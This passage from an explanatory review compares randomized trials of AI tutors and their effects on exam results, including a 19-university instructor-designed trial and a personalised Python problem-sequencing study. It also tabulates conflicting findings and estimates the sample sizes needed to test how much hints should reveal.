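*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite result. The trial ran from spring 2025 to spring 2026 and involved 7,200 students in 55 classes, mostly in applied subjects such as statistics and data analysis. Each instructor designed an AI tool for the class, with technical support from the researchers. The researchers then randomly assigned classes to start at once or wait a term.

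The study compared how much exam results changed from earlier years in classes with AI and in classes still waiting for it. For example, if scores rose from 70 to 74 in the classes with AI and from 70 to 71 in the waiting classes, the effect would be 3 points. The study counted only proctored exams on which students could not use AI. The AI tools raised scores by 0.32 standard deviations in the analysis of individual students and by 0.26 in the analysis of class averages.

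This is a large effect for an educational trial, though the plausible range for individual students runs from 0.06 to 0.59 SD. The researchers added the rule about AI-proof exams after registering their plan, and it removed ten class-terms (one class in one term) from the analysis. The rule is sensible, but changing the sample late weakens the result somewhat. The instructors were volunteers willing to build their own tools, so another university can't expect the same gain from handing out a chatbot.

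Li and colleagues credit the difference from Maryland to instructors' freedom to design for their own students. The tools also varied widely, and included homework coaches, practice tests, role-play with simulated clients, and guides to the course website. Most instructors required students to attempt a problem and explain their reasoning before getting an answer. One instructor changed the prompt several times to make the AI hold back, but it still "kept giving out details". The average effect combines all of these tools, so it can't be credited to better hints.

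### Changing the next problem instead of the hint

The Hechinger Report's *The quest to build a better AI tutor* (2026) describes an experiment in which a University of Pennsylvania team compared two ways of choosing practice problems. Close to 800 high-school students in Taiwan took a five-month online Python course with the same AI tutor, which was designed not to give away answers. Half got a fixed series of problems that went from easy to hard. For the other half, an algorithm chose each problem's difficulty based on the student's answers, code edits and conversations with the tutor.

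Students with the personalised series did better on the final exam, which they took without AI. The team equated the difference to six to nine months of extra schooling, but Angel Chung, who invented the tutor, called the conversion "not a perfect estimate". Such conversions depend on how much students of that age usually gain in a year, so they are hard to compare across studies.

Students with the personalised series also practised for about an hour per module, roughly twice as long as the others. The extra practice may account for much of the gain. If so, well-chosen problems helped because students kept working on them, not because the explanations were better. The experiment did not test whether the tutor's hints were too detailed, since both groups had the same tutor.

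### Why the results clash

| Trial | Learners | What the AI could reveal | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bastani and colleagues, plain chatbot | Nearly 1,000 high-school students across all groups | Everything | Practice without AI | Test 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues, hint tutor | Same trial | Hints, but not the answer | Practice without AI | No difference on the test |
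| Pardos and Bhandari | 274 participants | Help with the whole problem | Human-written help, or none | Similar to human help, better than none |
| ASSISTments, from Tithi and colleagues | Users of the platform | A full explanation | Teachers' explanations, or none | Similar to teachers' explanations, better than none |
| LearnLM Team | 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 | Guiding questions, checked by a person | Human tutors, or fixed hints | Next unit: 66.2% correct, against 60.7% and 56.2% |
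| Contractor and Reyes | Undergraduates | Everything | Study without AI | Higher test scores, with a smaller gain a week later |
| *One Click Away* | Students in 18 middle schools | Coaching without answers | Other programs and small-group teaching | 0.06 to 0.08 SD higher per year |
| Oreopoulos and colleagues | More than 6,000 middle-school students | Guidance on mistakes | Same software without AI | Marginal gains a week later, mainly with mastery rules |
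| Jing Liu and colleagues | 2,379 university students | Direct answers by default | Courses without the assistant | Course grades 0.29 to 0.37 SD lower |
| Li and colleagues | 7,200 university students | Varied, usually after an attempt | Classes that waited a term | Proctored exams 0.26 to 0.32 SD higher |
| Python study, from The Hechinger Report | Close to 800 high-school students | No answers, in either group | Same tutor, fixed order of problems | Higher exam scores |
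| Goblins study, from Barshay | 6,000 middle-school students | No answers, according to the company | Lighter users, not randomised | 0.11 SD higher |

What the AI could reveal, as listed in the table, does not predict the result. Some tutors that could reveal everything came out ahead and others behind. Results were also mixed for tutors that withheld the answer, counting as a disappointment one that doubled practice scores but made no difference to learning.

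Differences between the comparison groups explain some of this. In the Turkish trial, students without AI practised as usual and did as well as those with the hint tutor. In the Eedi trial, the weakest alternative was one fixed message. The two results are compatible, because a tutor that beats a fixed message may do no better than a well-run practice session.

The timing of help probably matters too. Eedi gave help only after a pupil had answered incorrectly, and most of Li and colleagues' instructors also required an attempt first. Students with the plain chatbot could ask for the solution before reading the problem properly. A student who has already tried and failed can compare the explanation with their own attempt and see what went wrong. None of these trials randomised the timing of help, so this remains a reasonable guess.

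Some of the disagreement comes from how learning was measured. The first question of the next unit, a proctored final exam and a course grade measure quite different things. Course grades are the least useful of these for judging hints, and the most alarming university result is based on them.

### No trial of hint detail alone

None of these trials isolated the effect of how much a generated hint reveals, or of whether it gives a reason. In the Turkish trial, the tutors also differed in accuracy. The Eedi trial compared a conversation with a fixed message, Oreopoulos and colleagues compared software with and without AI, and the Python study changed the problems. The closest test of giving reasons is still the 2019 iSnap experiment, but its hints did not come from a language model.

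The missing experiment would vary how much the tutor may tell students. Every student would have the same model, with the same correct solutions in its prompt. The tutor could ask one group leading questions at most, tell a second group the next step, and give a third group both the step and the reason for it. All the groups would take the same test a week later without AI. Pisan's ladder of help and Kadir's disclosure contracts already let software set limits of this kind.

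Size is the main obstacle. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of d standard deviations at the usual 5% level, a trial that assigns individual students at random needs about this many students in each group:

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

An experiment needs about 175 students per group to detect a difference of 0.30 SD, about 1,570 to detect 0.10 SD, and about 6,300 to detect 0.05 SD. A good pre-test lowers these numbers, and assigning whole classes instead of individual students raises them.

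Two competent tutors that differ only in the wording of their hints will probably differ less in their results than a tutor and no tutor would. The whole Khan Academy programme in Tennessee, practice included, had an effect of 0.06 to 0.08 SD a year. Li and colleagues report that even 7,200 students were too few to tell which of the instructors' designs had worked.
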